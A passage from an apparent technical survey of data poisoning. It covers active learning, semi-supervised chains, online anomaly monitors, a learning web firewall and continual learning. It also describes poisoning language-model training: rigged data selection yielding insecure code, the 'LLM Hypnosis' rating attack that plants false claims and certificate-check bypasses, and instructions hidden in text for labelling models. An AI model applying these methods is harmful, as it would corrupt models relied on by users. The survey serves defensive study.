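Zhi and colleagues also suggest combining several acquisition functions, though they did not test this. Combining entropy with least confidence would probably add little, since ALA did well against both while optimising only for entropy. Using separate models looks more promising. If the team scored the pool with a second model, trained from a different random start and kept private, an attacker who had access only to the first model should do no better than chance. The team would have to train another model, and labelling only examples that both models found uncertain would make active learning somewhat less efficient, because the two would also disagree about many clean images.

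Ren and colleagues tested a similar idea on instruction data. Their defence ranks every record with two selection programs and keeps the records whose worse rank is best, so a poisoned record has to rank well in both to be selected. With this defence, the selected data no longer contained insecure code, and the fine-tuned model wrote none in the 90 test cases. False statements fell from 3.59 to 0.67 times their frequency in the original data.

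No single selection program was safe against every attack. DEITA selected all the insecure code but did not raise the share of answers that refuse harmless requests, while IFD selected none of the insecure code but made those refusals about six times as common. Ren and colleagues found that an arbitrary pair of programs isn't safe either, so they paired programs whose rankings of the whole dataset agreed least. A defender can check this agreement without knowing which records are poisoned.

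This defence kept 90–96% of the valuable clean records that the original program would have chosen, while switching entirely to the second program kept only 51–60%. The defence increased computing time. On a pool of about 5,500 records, the second program needed 0.97 hours on a specialised processor, compared with 0.07 hours for the first, though the total was still far less than fine-tuning requires.

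Ren and colleagues also let the attacker choose among prepared answers using the combined score. The insecure code still did not get past the selection. False statements appeared at 0.56 times their frequency in the unselected data, up from 0.44. Because the attacker could only choose among existing answers, the test doesn't show whether someone could write new ones that satisfy both programs.

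## Manipulating the labels that selected examples receive

A selected image affects the model only after it gets a label. A dishonest annotator can give it a false label, and even an honest one who labels it correctly can miss a trigger that an attacker has hidden in it. Some systems also let the model label part of the data, so no person looks at those images. Collecting several labels for each image helps a lot against one dishonest annotator, but very little against an image that misleads every annotator.

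### Tampering after selection

The simplest attack on labels is to change them. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives an example from chatbot training, in which annotators compare answers and mark the better one. A malicious annotator could mark the worse answer as better for particular prompts, and the chatbot might then learn to give poor answers to those prompts. After release, users whose ratings serve as labels could do the same.

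An annotator also knows which items the model selected, so everything the annotator alters goes into training, whereas images an outsider plants in the pool may never be selected. Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, measured the effect of this difference. A small image classifier started with about 2% of its data and then, in each of 15 rounds, selected the 1,500 images it was least confident about. In some runs, Mendez poisoned 1% or 5% of the whole pool before selection. In others, Mendez poisoned the same percentage of each batch after selection.

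The runs used handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. One trigger, LIRA, adds faint noise designed using the model's gradients, and the other, WaNet, slightly warps the image. The table shows the final attack success rates.

| Images and trigger | 1%, before selection | 1%, after selection | 5%, before selection | 5%, after selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
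| Digits, noise | 86.8% | 99.7% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| Digits, warping | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs, noise | 53.7% | 75.4% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| Traffic signs, warping | 62.8% | 86.5% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 81.5% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 51.0% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.2% |

Poisoning after selection was more effective in all 12 comparisons, by as much as 38 percentage points. According to Mendez, this is because every image altered at that stage is used in training, whereas the model may not select poisoned images from the pool.

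This is probably right, but random selection alone wouldn't explain the gap. At 1%, poisoning each batch puts 15 bad images into every round, or 225 in total. Poisoning 1% of the pool of 47,400 digit images gives 474 bad images. The model selects 22,500 images, a little under half the pool, so a random choice would include about 225 of the 474, and the two attackers would be level. The gap suggests that the model selected fewer poisoned images than chance would, or selected them at times less useful to the attacker. As in ALA's later rounds, the model may have learned the trigger and become confident about the remaining poisoned images.

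Mendez concludes that an attacker who poisons the pool needs a higher poison rate. The results only partly support this. The attack's success rose with the poison rate in four of the six cases, but fell from 87% to 62% for digits with the noise trigger.

An attacker who can see the selected batch can also choose which of its images to alter. In another experiment, with simple visible triggers and 5% poison, Mendez got the best results by altering the images in each batch that the model was most confident about. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 90% with these images, compared with 73% for images chosen at random and 33% for the least confident ones. This choice also lowered accuracy on clean images by nine percentage points, and by 32 points in a deeper network, so a routine accuracy test could reveal this version of the attack.

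An attacker who has to keep the labels correct can usefully poison only images of the target class, and a batch may contain too few of them. A batch of 1,500 traffic signs contains about 35 images per class on average, fewer than the 75 that a 5% poison rate allows. With correct labels and the noise trigger, the attack succeeded 22% of the time on traffic signs and 91% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

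Mendez doubts that outsiders could usually tamper with a batch after selection, and considers the attack more plausible when a team outsources its labelling. Even then, a contractor who can change labels may be unable to add a trigger to the images. The contractor would need access to the stored files, or an accomplice who had already planted triggered images in the pool.

The figures for poisoning before selection may also overstate what an outsider could achieve. The attacker in this comparison was not limited to images of the target class, so the poisoned images apparently carried false labels. In practice, an outsider would have to get each false label past an annotator, but this comparison used software in place of annotators.

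### Images that deserve the attacker's label

Double-Cross is an attack that an outsider can carry out even when the annotators are honest. Suppose a company trains a classifier to block racist advertisements. An attacker uploads harmless advertisements that contain a faint pattern, and annotators correctly label them "acceptable". Once the classifier has learned to connect the pattern with that label, the attacker adds the pattern to racist advertisements to get them past the classifier.

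Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues require that the model select the planted images, that a person give them the label the attacker wants, and that retraining on them create the backdoor. Their attackers can query the model but, unlike the attacker in Zhi and colleagues' ALA attack, don't know its architecture or parameters. The grey-box attacker sees the probability of every class and knows the acquisition function, while the black-box attacker sees only the predicted class.

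To make the trigger, the attacker trains a separate neural network, using up to about 520,000 queries to the target model:

1. The network proposes a pattern. If the pattern is too strong or too weak, the network receives a penalty, and the attacker doesn't query the target model.
2. Otherwise, the attacker adds the pattern to an image of the class that the backdoor should produce, and queries the target model.
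3. The grey-box attacker penalises a large margin between the two most likely classes, since the model selects images with a small margin. The black-box attacker penalises a correct prediction, on the assumption that a model that gets an image wrong is probably unsure about it.
4. After many repetitions, the attacker adds one finished pattern to many images of the target class and submits them.

The requirements conflict. A stronger pattern is easier for the model to learn and more likely to make it uncertain enough to select the image, but annotators may notice it. The pattern must also have conflicting effects before and after retraining, first making the model uncertain about the target class and then making it predict that class.

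The attackers deal with part of this by using a stronger pattern at test time, when no annotator will see it. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 times as strong as in training. If the model doesn't select an image, the attackers can submit another, but one conspicuous image could alert an annotator. When training the pattern-making network, they therefore average the selection penalty over a batch of images but sum the visibility penalties.

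Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes), CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They report that, for both attackers, triggered images were classified as the chosen class over 90% of the time. That figure evidently comes from ImageNet. For the two smaller datasets they give only black-box results, which averaged 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN. They found it harder to hide a pattern in the small images of these datasets.

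The attack needed a small share of the training data, though this could still mean hundreds of images or more. On ImageNet, at most 778 triggered images entered a retraining pass over 1.2 million images. On CIFAR-10, an average of 28 entered each of 50 passes, or about 1,400 in total. Spreading the triggered images over more passes can help the attack. In one grey-box test, 256 in each of two passes worked better than 512 in a single pass.

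All of these models had already trained on a full dataset. A model trained on only a small seed set would be uncertain about many more images. That should make it easier for an attacker to get images selected when, as here, the system sends an annotator every image whose margin is below a fixed threshold. If the system could select only a limited number of images, the extra uncertainty about clean images would make the attacker's images less likely to be selected.

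The researchers also tried the attack on human annotators through Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that combines active learning with paid workers. They used their own model, so no customer was at risk. All the triggered images had margins below the service's default threshold of 0.5, which was easier to meet than the 0.3 in their other experiments. Three workers then labeled each of 1,000 images, 210 of them triggered, choosing from five classes or "unsure".

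The triggered images received the attacker's label 98.1% of the time, while clean images received the correct label 99.1% of the time. The few failures were all crayfish marked "unsure", and no triggered image received a wrong class. The test measured only labeling, so the evidence that such images create a backdoor comes from the earlier simulations.

Training the model to resist small changes to its inputs reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 15–23%. Warning annotators about triggers may help less than it seems, because the attacker can vary the pattern and make it hard to describe.

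When the model is confident about an image, SageMaker adds the image to the training data with the model's own label, which could let an attacker avoid the human check. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that the attacker could design a trigger to raise the model's confidence in the desired label, though they did not test this.

### A chain of images that carries a wrong label

In semi-supervised learning, most of the labels a model trains on are its own guesses. FixMatch, one of the more accurate techniques, misclassifies only about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images, and experiments with it typically use 40 or 250 labelled images. Such results make the approach attractive to a team that can't afford many labels.

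Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed how an attacker can steer the guesses without touching a single label. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call one particular truck a bird. Adding a copy of the truck to the unlabelled data doesn't work, because the model labels it correctly from similar images. The attacker instead starts with a correctly labelled bird $x'$ and adds a series of blends between it and the truck $x^*$:

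$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)x' + \alpha x^*.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the image is the bird, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the truck. The model first learns the labelled bird and becomes confident that the next image in the chain, which looks almost identical, is also a bird. Training on that guess makes it more confident about the image after that, and so on. In one run, the model recognised the starting image after about ten epochs, and the wrong label reached the target at around epoch 80.

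Carlini tried 11 ways of spacing the images in the chain, and the most effective put three times as many near the start as near the target. When too few were near the target, the label often spread about 90% of the way along the chain and stopped. Splitting the same number of images between several chains worked less well than using them all in one.

The attack succeeded in 67% of trials when poison made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% at 0.5%, averaged over three datasets and three recent techniques. For CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 images. Each combination of dataset, technique and poison rate had only eight trials, so small differences between them mean little. A larger test used 1,600 FixMatch models, each trained on half the unlabelled data for a quarter of the usual time. The attack succeeded on 51% of these models, and its success rate varied with the label the attacker wanted,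 from 25% for "horse" to 85% for some others.

More accurate techniques were easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked more than 80% of the time against the three recent techniques in the main comparison, but rarely against four older ones with about 60% accuracy. The attack also worked less often against the recent techniques when Carlini weakened them by using a smaller model and less training. He argues that a better technique extracts more information from unlabelled images. Such a technique is good at passing a label from one image to a similar one, as the chain requires. He developed the attack mainly on the recent techniques, which might account for some of the difference, though he thinks this is unlikely because the attack is so simple.

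Having more labels can make a model more accurate without making it more vulnerable to attack. When the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images rose from 40 to 4,000, the number of successful attacks out of eight fell from five to one on the technique MixMatch and from five to two on UDA, but stayed at seven on FixMatch. Teams may be at greater risk early in a project, because they have fewer labels then and the model has to guess more.

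In the basic attack, the attacker knows one of the labelled images. Without that knowledge, Carlini had to poison 1% of the unlabelled data to give the target image the label he wanted about half the time, though the image got a wrong label in every trial.

Starting from a pretrained model can reduce the need for clean examples, but it can also help an attacker. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can search for an image that is very close to the target but that the model already puts in the wanted class, and then build a much shorter chain. This worked in eight of ten trials with 0.1% poison.

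The wrong label moves along the chain one image at a time, which makes the attack detectable. Carlini recorded the model's prediction for every unlabelled image after each epoch, then looked for images whose predictions changed in the same way as another image's had one epoch earlier. Predictions for ordinary images depend on many other images, while predictions for images in the chain depend mostly on each other. When the attack had succeeded, this test separated the poisoned images perfectly from the clean ones. When the attack had failed, the test still found every poisoned image but also flagged about 0.1% of clean ones. The defence doubles the training time because the team has to retrain the model after removing the flagged images, and Carlini expects future attacks to get around it.

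### Labels from a language model

A language model can also replace the annotator, as in the cold-start remedy that Xia and colleagues describe. A student model trained on the language model's labels inherits its mistakes, and their effect depends on which examples are mislabeled as well as how many.

Suppose a language model labels 10,000 comments as abusive or harmless, and 95% of the labels are right. If the 500 errors are scattered at random, correct labels on similar comments will mostly outweigh them. But if all 500 fall among 600 comments that use a particular slang word, 83% of the labels in that group are wrong, and a model trained on the labels will probably learn the wrong rule for it. Someone who checks 200 labels at random would expect about ten errors in either case.

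An attacker may be able to create such a cluster. If the team labels data with a public model, the attacker can run it privately, try many wordings, and submit only those it mislabels. Ren and colleagues' attackers did much the same with a copy of a program that selects training data. An attacker might even write a comment containing an instruction to the labelling model, which a person would probably recognise as strange.

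When the language model writes whole examples, checking them by eye may not be enough. Clarke and colleagues showed this with lists of numbers, for a student that started from the same parameters as its teacher.

### Why three annotators can be no better than one

Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, and each makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

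$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

With three annotators per example, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but 5,000 labels cover only 1,666 examples instead of 5,000. With five annotators, the error rate would be about 0.9%.

Voting also limits a dishonest annotator's influence. If one of the three always votes for the wrong label, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the other two makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time. Two dishonest annotators can decide the vote, but only if they receive the same example. If two annotators on a team of 20 are working together, and each example goes to three annotators chosen at random, the two will both receive only 1.6% of the examples.

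The calculation changes when annotators make mistakes for the same reason. If a photograph of a 5 is so blurred that everyone reads it as a 6, each annotator is close to 100% likely to mislabel it, whatever their average error rate, and all three will vote for the wrong label.

Let $c$ be the share of examples that mislead everyone, and $e$ the rate of independent mistakes on the rest. A majority of three is then wrong at a rate of

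$$c + (1-c)(3e^2 - 2e^3).$$

In the table, each annotator is still wrong 10% of the time overall. Only the source of the mistakes changes.

| Examples that mislead everyone | Independent mistakes on the rest | Error rate of the majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |

In the last row, three annotators are no better than one. Adding more annotators can reduce the error rate only to $c$, and an attacker who plants misleading examples controls part of $c$. If the acquisition function favours those examples, $c$ will be higher among the selected examples than in the pool.

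A planted example that misleads every annotator may even look unusually reliable, because they all agree on its label. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of examples independently, they disagree on 27% of examples, and when all three agree they are wrong only about once in 730 times. A team that rechecked only the split votes for this reason would never recheck an example that had misled everyone.

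Double-Cross images get through for a different reason. A triggered photograph of a Rottweiler still shows a Rottweiler, so adding annotators only confirms the label the attacker wants. In the SageMaker test, three workers looked at each image, and the triggered images did almost as well as the clean ones.

Voting among models has a similar weakness. Carlini used the same eight pairs of starting and target images to attack FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poison, every attack succeeded, so a majority vote among the three would have been wrong about all eight targets. Asking one language model the same question three times would probably help even less. A second, different model would help only on inputs where it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

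An additional check is more useful if it uses different evidence from the earlier votes. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues show a triggered image that looks normal at first but has a visible pattern when enlarged. A reviewer who enlarges a few of the unanimously labelled images, or checks whether many came from the same uploader, might notice a problem that a fourth ordinary vote would miss.

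## Manipulating systems that keep learning after release

With online learning, a released system may update on spam reports, ratings or network traffic that nobody has checked, whereas in active learning an annotator at least sees an example before the model learns from it.

When a system keeps learning after release, an attacker can poison it in steps, each building on the last. Suppose a network monitor blocks unusual requests and learns from the rest. It would block the request the attacker wants to send, so the attacker begins with a milder one that just passes. Learning from that request shifts the monitor's range of normal traffic slightly towards the attacker's intended request, so the next one can go a little further. The shift can also make the monitor block legitimate requests at the other end of the range, and it then stops learning from them.

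### How far accepted points can move a centre

The simplest monitor of this kind stores the average of its past data, called the centre, and accepts any new point within a fixed distance $r$ of the centre. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed attacks on this method in 2006. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) extended the analysis to monitors that forget old data.

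Suppose the centre is the average of $n$ honest points, and the attacker wants the monitor to accept a point $4r$ away, which means moving the centre by $3r$. The attacker's best next point is on the line towards the target, exactly $r$ from the current centre, because the monitor rejects anything further out.

If the monitor keeps all its data, the first attack point is one of $n+1$ points, so it moves the average by $r/(n+1)$. The attacker places the second point at distance $r$ from the new centre, which moves it by another $r/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ attack points, the total shift is

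$$r\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le r\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The bound is close to the exact sum unless $n$ is very small. Each new point has less effect as the data accumulate, so the attacker's progress slows.

A monitor with a fixed window of $n$ points discards an old point whenever it accepts a new one. Every attack point then has a weight of $1/n$, however many came before it, and the total shift is

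$$\frac{ri}{n}.$$

The table gives the shift after 1,000 attack points.

| Honest points at the start ($n$) | All data kept | Fixed window of $n$ points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $4.6r$ | $100r$ |
| 1,000 | $0.7r$ | $r$ |

An attacker needs about 190 points to reach the $3r$ in the example if the monitor started with ten points and keeps everything, or about 19,000 if it started with 1,000. If the monitor keeps a fixed window instead, 30 points are enough for a window of ten and 3,000 for a window of 1,000.

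The loop accounts for much of the shift in the small dataset. In the earlier example of an average with a fixed bound $B$, adding 1,000 bad values to ten clean ones would move the average by $0.99B$, and no number of bad values could move it further than $B$. Here the bound moves with the centre, so the shift has no such limit.

Keeping all the data is safer, but it also stops the monitor from adapting to changes in honest traffic, which is usually the reason for using online learning. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied different ways to choose which point to remove. They derived the linear formula for a monitor that removes an average point, and found the same expected shift when it removes a random one. Removing the oldest point is no safer.

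An attacker could still move the centre at a steady rate when the monitor discarded the point most similar to each new one, even though this rule should preserve variety. This was the result in simulations with a window of 100 points and up to 500 attack points. The attack progressed faster when each point had more features, and with many features it was faster than the attack on the monitor that removes an average point.

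### What honest traffic changes

These formulas describe a very strong attacker, who always knows the current centre and sends every point the system receives. Kloft and Laskov defend the first assumption by arguing that an attacker who can watch the same traffic can compute roughly the same centre. The second assumption is much less realistic, because honest users normally keep sending requests during an attack.

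Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the traffic, and let $D$ be the current shift measured in radii. With a window of $n$ points, an attack point moves the centre forward by $1/n$. An honest point moves it back by $D/n$ on average, because honest traffic is still centred on the original position. The expected change per arriving point is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\nu-(1-\nu)D\bigr),$$

which is zero when

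$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by only about $0.05r$, however long the attack lasts. It takes half the traffic to move it by $r$, and three-quarters to move it by $3r$. The window size doesn't change this limit, but it affects how quickly the shift approaches it. At 5% of the traffic, the expected shift is halfway to its limit after about seven arrivals with a window of ten, and about 730 with a window of 1,000.

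A newly released system may be easy to attack because it gets few requests from honest users, even if it started with plenty of data. An attacker who sends 300 requests a day accounts for 75% of the traffic when honest users send 100 in total, but only 0.3% when they send 100,000.

The limit assumes that the monitor learns from every honest point, including those it would now reject. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and drop it later in the paper. Without it, once the centre has moved by more than $r$, even the most typical honest request falls outside the accepted range and no longer pulls the centre back. But the monitor is then blocking many honest users, which its operator should notice. Kloft and Laskov show that stopping the updates when false alarms become too frequent also limits the attack. Their experiments with real web traffic support their bounds.

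### A firewall that learns from live traffic

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a working spam filter with emails full of ordinary words, so that it blocked legitimate mail. The attack on the centre is instead meant to get something harmful accepted.

*WAPP*, a study from September 2026, tests the second kind of attack on a web firewall. The firewall learns an allowlist of the characters and formats that each field on a website normally receives, and it blocks everything else. In the first experiments, it learned from all traffic that an existing firewall had let through. The poison consisted of harmful requests in that traffic.

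One test used the username field of a deliberately insecure practice website. The researchers added poison to 990 clean requests and then tried ten attacks. The results for the two lowest poison rates are averages over three runs.

| Poison rate | Approximate number of poisoned requests | Attacks admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

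An allowlist can be much more sensitive to a few requests than an average, which five requests among nearly a thousand would hardly move. A special character may need to appear only a few times to get onto the list, and clean requests without it don't remove it. More clean traffic would probably not help much, though the experiment kept its amount fixed. The poisoned firewall also blocked none of the 15 legitimate usernames in the test, so its operator would have seen no increase in complaints.

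The firewall did worse on a comment field, where it admitted three of the ten attacks even without poison, because ordinary comments contain much of the same punctuation as the attacks.

The researchers then added a trust filter that uses seven signals. One is whether requests for a page come from at least 50 internet addresses and are spread over at least 12 hours. Another allows a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values in a field. None of them requires a clean dataset to start from.

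On a separate dataset of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, the full set of signals cut the number of admitted attacks from 23 to 6 out of 66. The study's overall resilience score, which also counts how many of the learned rules accept an attack, rose from 53% to 90%. An older statistical method scored 62%. About a third of the poisoned requests still got through the filter, but the frequency rule kept most of them from affecting the allowlist. Without that rule, the score fell to 77%.

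Spreading a simulated attack over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours did not defeat the frequency rule. The chosen character never appeared in more than half of the values. As with the centre, the attacker needs a large share of the traffic. A slash, which some attacks require, appeared in 7% of legitimate comments, so an attacker would have to write about 89% of all comments to raise its frequency to 90%.

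The same rule also blocks a lot of legitimate traffic. With the complete defence, the firewall admitted no attacks on the username or comment field at poison rates of up to 10%, but it blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test. It blocked "Great product, arrived on time!" because of the comma and the exclamation mark.

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 10% solved the problem for usernames. In another test, the firewall then accepted all 43 legitimate names and blocked all 13 real attacks. But this test used clean training data, and a low threshold is much easier for an attacker to reach. In the comment field, an attacker could bring the slash up to 10% by writing about 3% of the comments, if those comments passed the other checks. The experiments used test websites with simulated traffic, so the effect on real users could be quite different.

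### Learning one task after another

Many systems update in larger steps. In continual learning, a model trains on a series of datasets, called tasks, and usually loses access to each one before the next arrives. Training only on the new task tends to erase what the model learned before. A common remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for moving the parameters away from their previous values. If $w_{t-1}$ are the parameters before task $t$ and $L_t$ is the error on the new data, the update minimises

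$$L_t(w)+\frac{1}{2}\|w-w_{t-1}\|_{H_t}^{2}.$$

The matrix $H_t$ sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. A large penalty protects the model against a poisoned task, but it also prevents the model from learning much from a clean one.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a model that keeps learning after release can still converge on the right answer under attack as the number of tasks $T$ grows. They classify attacks in three ways. An attack is frequent if it hits a fixed share of all tasks, and infrequent if it hits only a fixed number. It is bounded if the size of each manipulation, measured by its average square, grows more slowly than $T$, and unbounded otherwise. It is shifted if it changes the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if it adds noise that averages to zero.

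| Frequency | Size | Direction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Converges with a suitable defence |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Converges, and a suitable defence speeds it up |

Frequent shifts are so harmful because the error depends on the share of bad data, as it does with a simple average, and doesn't fade as more tasks arrive. The model could correct this error only by identifying the bad tasks, but a deliberate shift can look exactly like a genuine change in the data. Unbounded noise has no consistent direction, but it can grow fast enough to outweigh the clean data.

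The claim in the paper's abstract that "no defense succeeds" in the first two cases is broader than the theorem. Hu and Duan prove that for some problems, no method of the form above can guarantee convergence. A particular attack may still fail, and the proof doesn't cover systems that store old examples and train on them again.

For infrequent attacks, their defence compares the two most recent updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything earlier. If the result is unusually large, the system discards both updates, since it can't tell which one was poisoned. In a linear model where the attacker changes only the labels, the remaining error is at most on the order of

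$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

after $K$ poisoned tasks, where $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of a false alarm. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples this bound, while doubling the total number of tasks halves it.

Hu and Duan tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned. The defence detected every attack. On CIFAR-100, where they trained only the last layer of a pretrained model, accuracy alone did not clearly indicate an attack.

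The theory is hard to apply to a system that has had few updates. "Frequent" and "infrequent" describe what happens as the number of tasks grows without limit, so a team that has made 20 updates and found two of them poisoned can't tell which case applies.

### One bad task

According to the theory, a system eventually recovers from a single poisoned task, but the damage can be large in the meantime. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who can alter one task and has no access to the model or to any other data. The attacker leaves the labels correct and only applies ordinary distortions, such as blur.

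In one experiment, a model learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes in five tasks of two classes each. The attacker blurred every image of one class in the third task, so the model could easily tell that task's two classes apart by the blur, without learning what the objects look like. The table shows accuracy on the other four tasks at the end of training.

| Training method | Earlier tasks, clean / poisoned | Later tasks, clean / poisoned |
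| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks together | 93.4% / 93.8% | 92.4% / 92.7% |
| One task at a time, no stored examples | 62.3% / 43.8% | 63.9% / 50.2% |
| One task at a time, 2,000 stored examples | 73.9% / 73.8% | 86.4% / 86.9% |

In the middle row, the model used Learning without Forgetting, which trains it to keep its outputs close to those of its previous version. The poisoned task lowered accuracy on classes the attacker had never touched, including those the model learned later. When the model trained on all the tasks together, or on each new task along with a small store of old images, the damage stayed within the poisoned task. The store was sure to be clean because the attacker could alter only one task. If poisoned images got into the store, the model would train on them repeatedly.

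The size of the effect depended on the training method. With elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important parameters, the same attack hardly affected later tasks, though that model was only 18% accurate overall even without poisoning.

For this attack, Pawlak and colleagues had to distort nearly every image in the affected classes, and distorting 80% of them did much less damage. Distorting nearly every image would be unrealistic for a large dataset built from many sources, but a single supplier might provide an entire small update. Poisoning the first task did the most lasting damage, although a team usually has more control over its first dataset than over later ones.

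Validating the model on held-out data from each new task may miss the attack, because that data contains the same blur and the model does reasonably well on it. Pawlak and colleagues instead measured how much the model's internal activations changed during each task and compared this with the change during an early task known to be clean. With a simple threshold, this method caught 80% of the tasks with blur in every class and 60% of those with blur in half the classes. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks.

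### Steering a shared model through ratings

Developers of chatbots periodically retrain them on ratings from ordinary users. A user can't write the answers that go into this training data, because the chatbot writes them, so the process may look fairly safe. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe a way round this:

1. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers, for example that a "wag" is an African animal or that no such species exists.
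2. When the model gives the false answer, the attacker rates it positively. The true answer gets a negative rating.
3. The developer adds these ratings to everyone else's and trains the shared model on them.

The coin makes both answers likely. The model has to give the false answer fairly often for the attacker to reward it, but if it already gave that answer every time, rewarding it would change little. GPT-5 gave the unwanted answer in 43% of trials, so this step also worked on a much stronger model than those used in the training experiments.

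The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings, 10% of which were malicious. In two-option questions about invented things such as the wag, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a Wag?" in the coin prompt. The test questions did not mention a coin. Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed.

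The researchers repeated the attack with false financial news, and the rate at which the model chose the false headline rose from 34% to about 81%. With only 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, just as backdoors in language models depend on the number of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other things and so don't counteract them.

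An attacker can influence a model's choice between two answers much more easily than the answers it writes itself. When asked what a wag is without being given options, the attacked model went back to its original answers, even with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them malicious. With 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, but an ordinary user is very unlikely to control half of all ratings.

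The exception was insecure code. The attacker rewarded code that turns off the check on a website's security certificate, which would let someone intercept the connection. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were malicious, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to make it assert a new fact. This makes the code result more worrying than the one about the invented animal, which the paper emphasizes more.

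The attack's effect also depends heavily on the training method. The results above come from KTO, which learns from separate positive and negative ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the effect was only about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These numbers look much weaker than those for KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

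A commercial developer might also notice one account sending hundreds of coin-flip prompts, or limit how many ratings it accepts from each user. The experiments included no such checks. They also covered only one round of training, so they don't show whether an attacker could use a slightly altered model to go further in the next round, as with the centre.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was posting racist and other offensive messages. There is little public evidence that users caused this by retraining the chatbot, though people often describe it that way.

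The main first-hand account is Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology by Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research. Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, and called Microsoft's failure to prepare for it a "critical oversight". As PCWorld noted, he did not explain how the attack worked. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills" to get inappropriate responses.

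Microsoft intended Tay to learn from its users. Its website told visitors that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Neowin quotes Lee as writing that Microsoft expected the system to improve through more interaction. But neither statement establishes that Tay's parameters changed in those first 24 hours.

Tay produced some of its offensive messages by repeating sentences when users asked it to, which a program can do without learning anything. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also added the repeated phrases to its vocabulary, but did not confirm it. eWeek reported that Tay later generated offensive messages of its own. Those could have come from learning after release, the surrounding conversation, or its original training data. A record of changes to the model during those hours could distinguish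 between these explanations, but Lee's account doesn't include one.

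## Detecting and limiting manipulation when clean data are scarce

Most checks for poisoned data compare new examples with data the team already trusts. A team with a seed set of 200 photographs has little to compare them with, and much of what arrives next will look unusual simply because it is new. The first photograph of a stop sign in snow may differ from the seed images more than an ordinary stop sign with a faint trigger does. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCR* that even when a detector has clean reference images, harmless variation looks suspicious if those images don't cover it.

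### Reading a random sample

The simplest check that needs no reference data is to have people read a random sample. If a share $p$ of the data is bad, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen items include at least one bad item is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $k$ gives roughly $3/p$.

| Poison rate | Items to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.5% | about 600 |
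| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect every example in a large dataset, but a team with little data can read much of what it has. If ten of 200 seed photographs are bad, reading about 50 gives a 95% chance of finding one. (The formula gives 59, but it ignores that each photograph read leaves fewer unread.)

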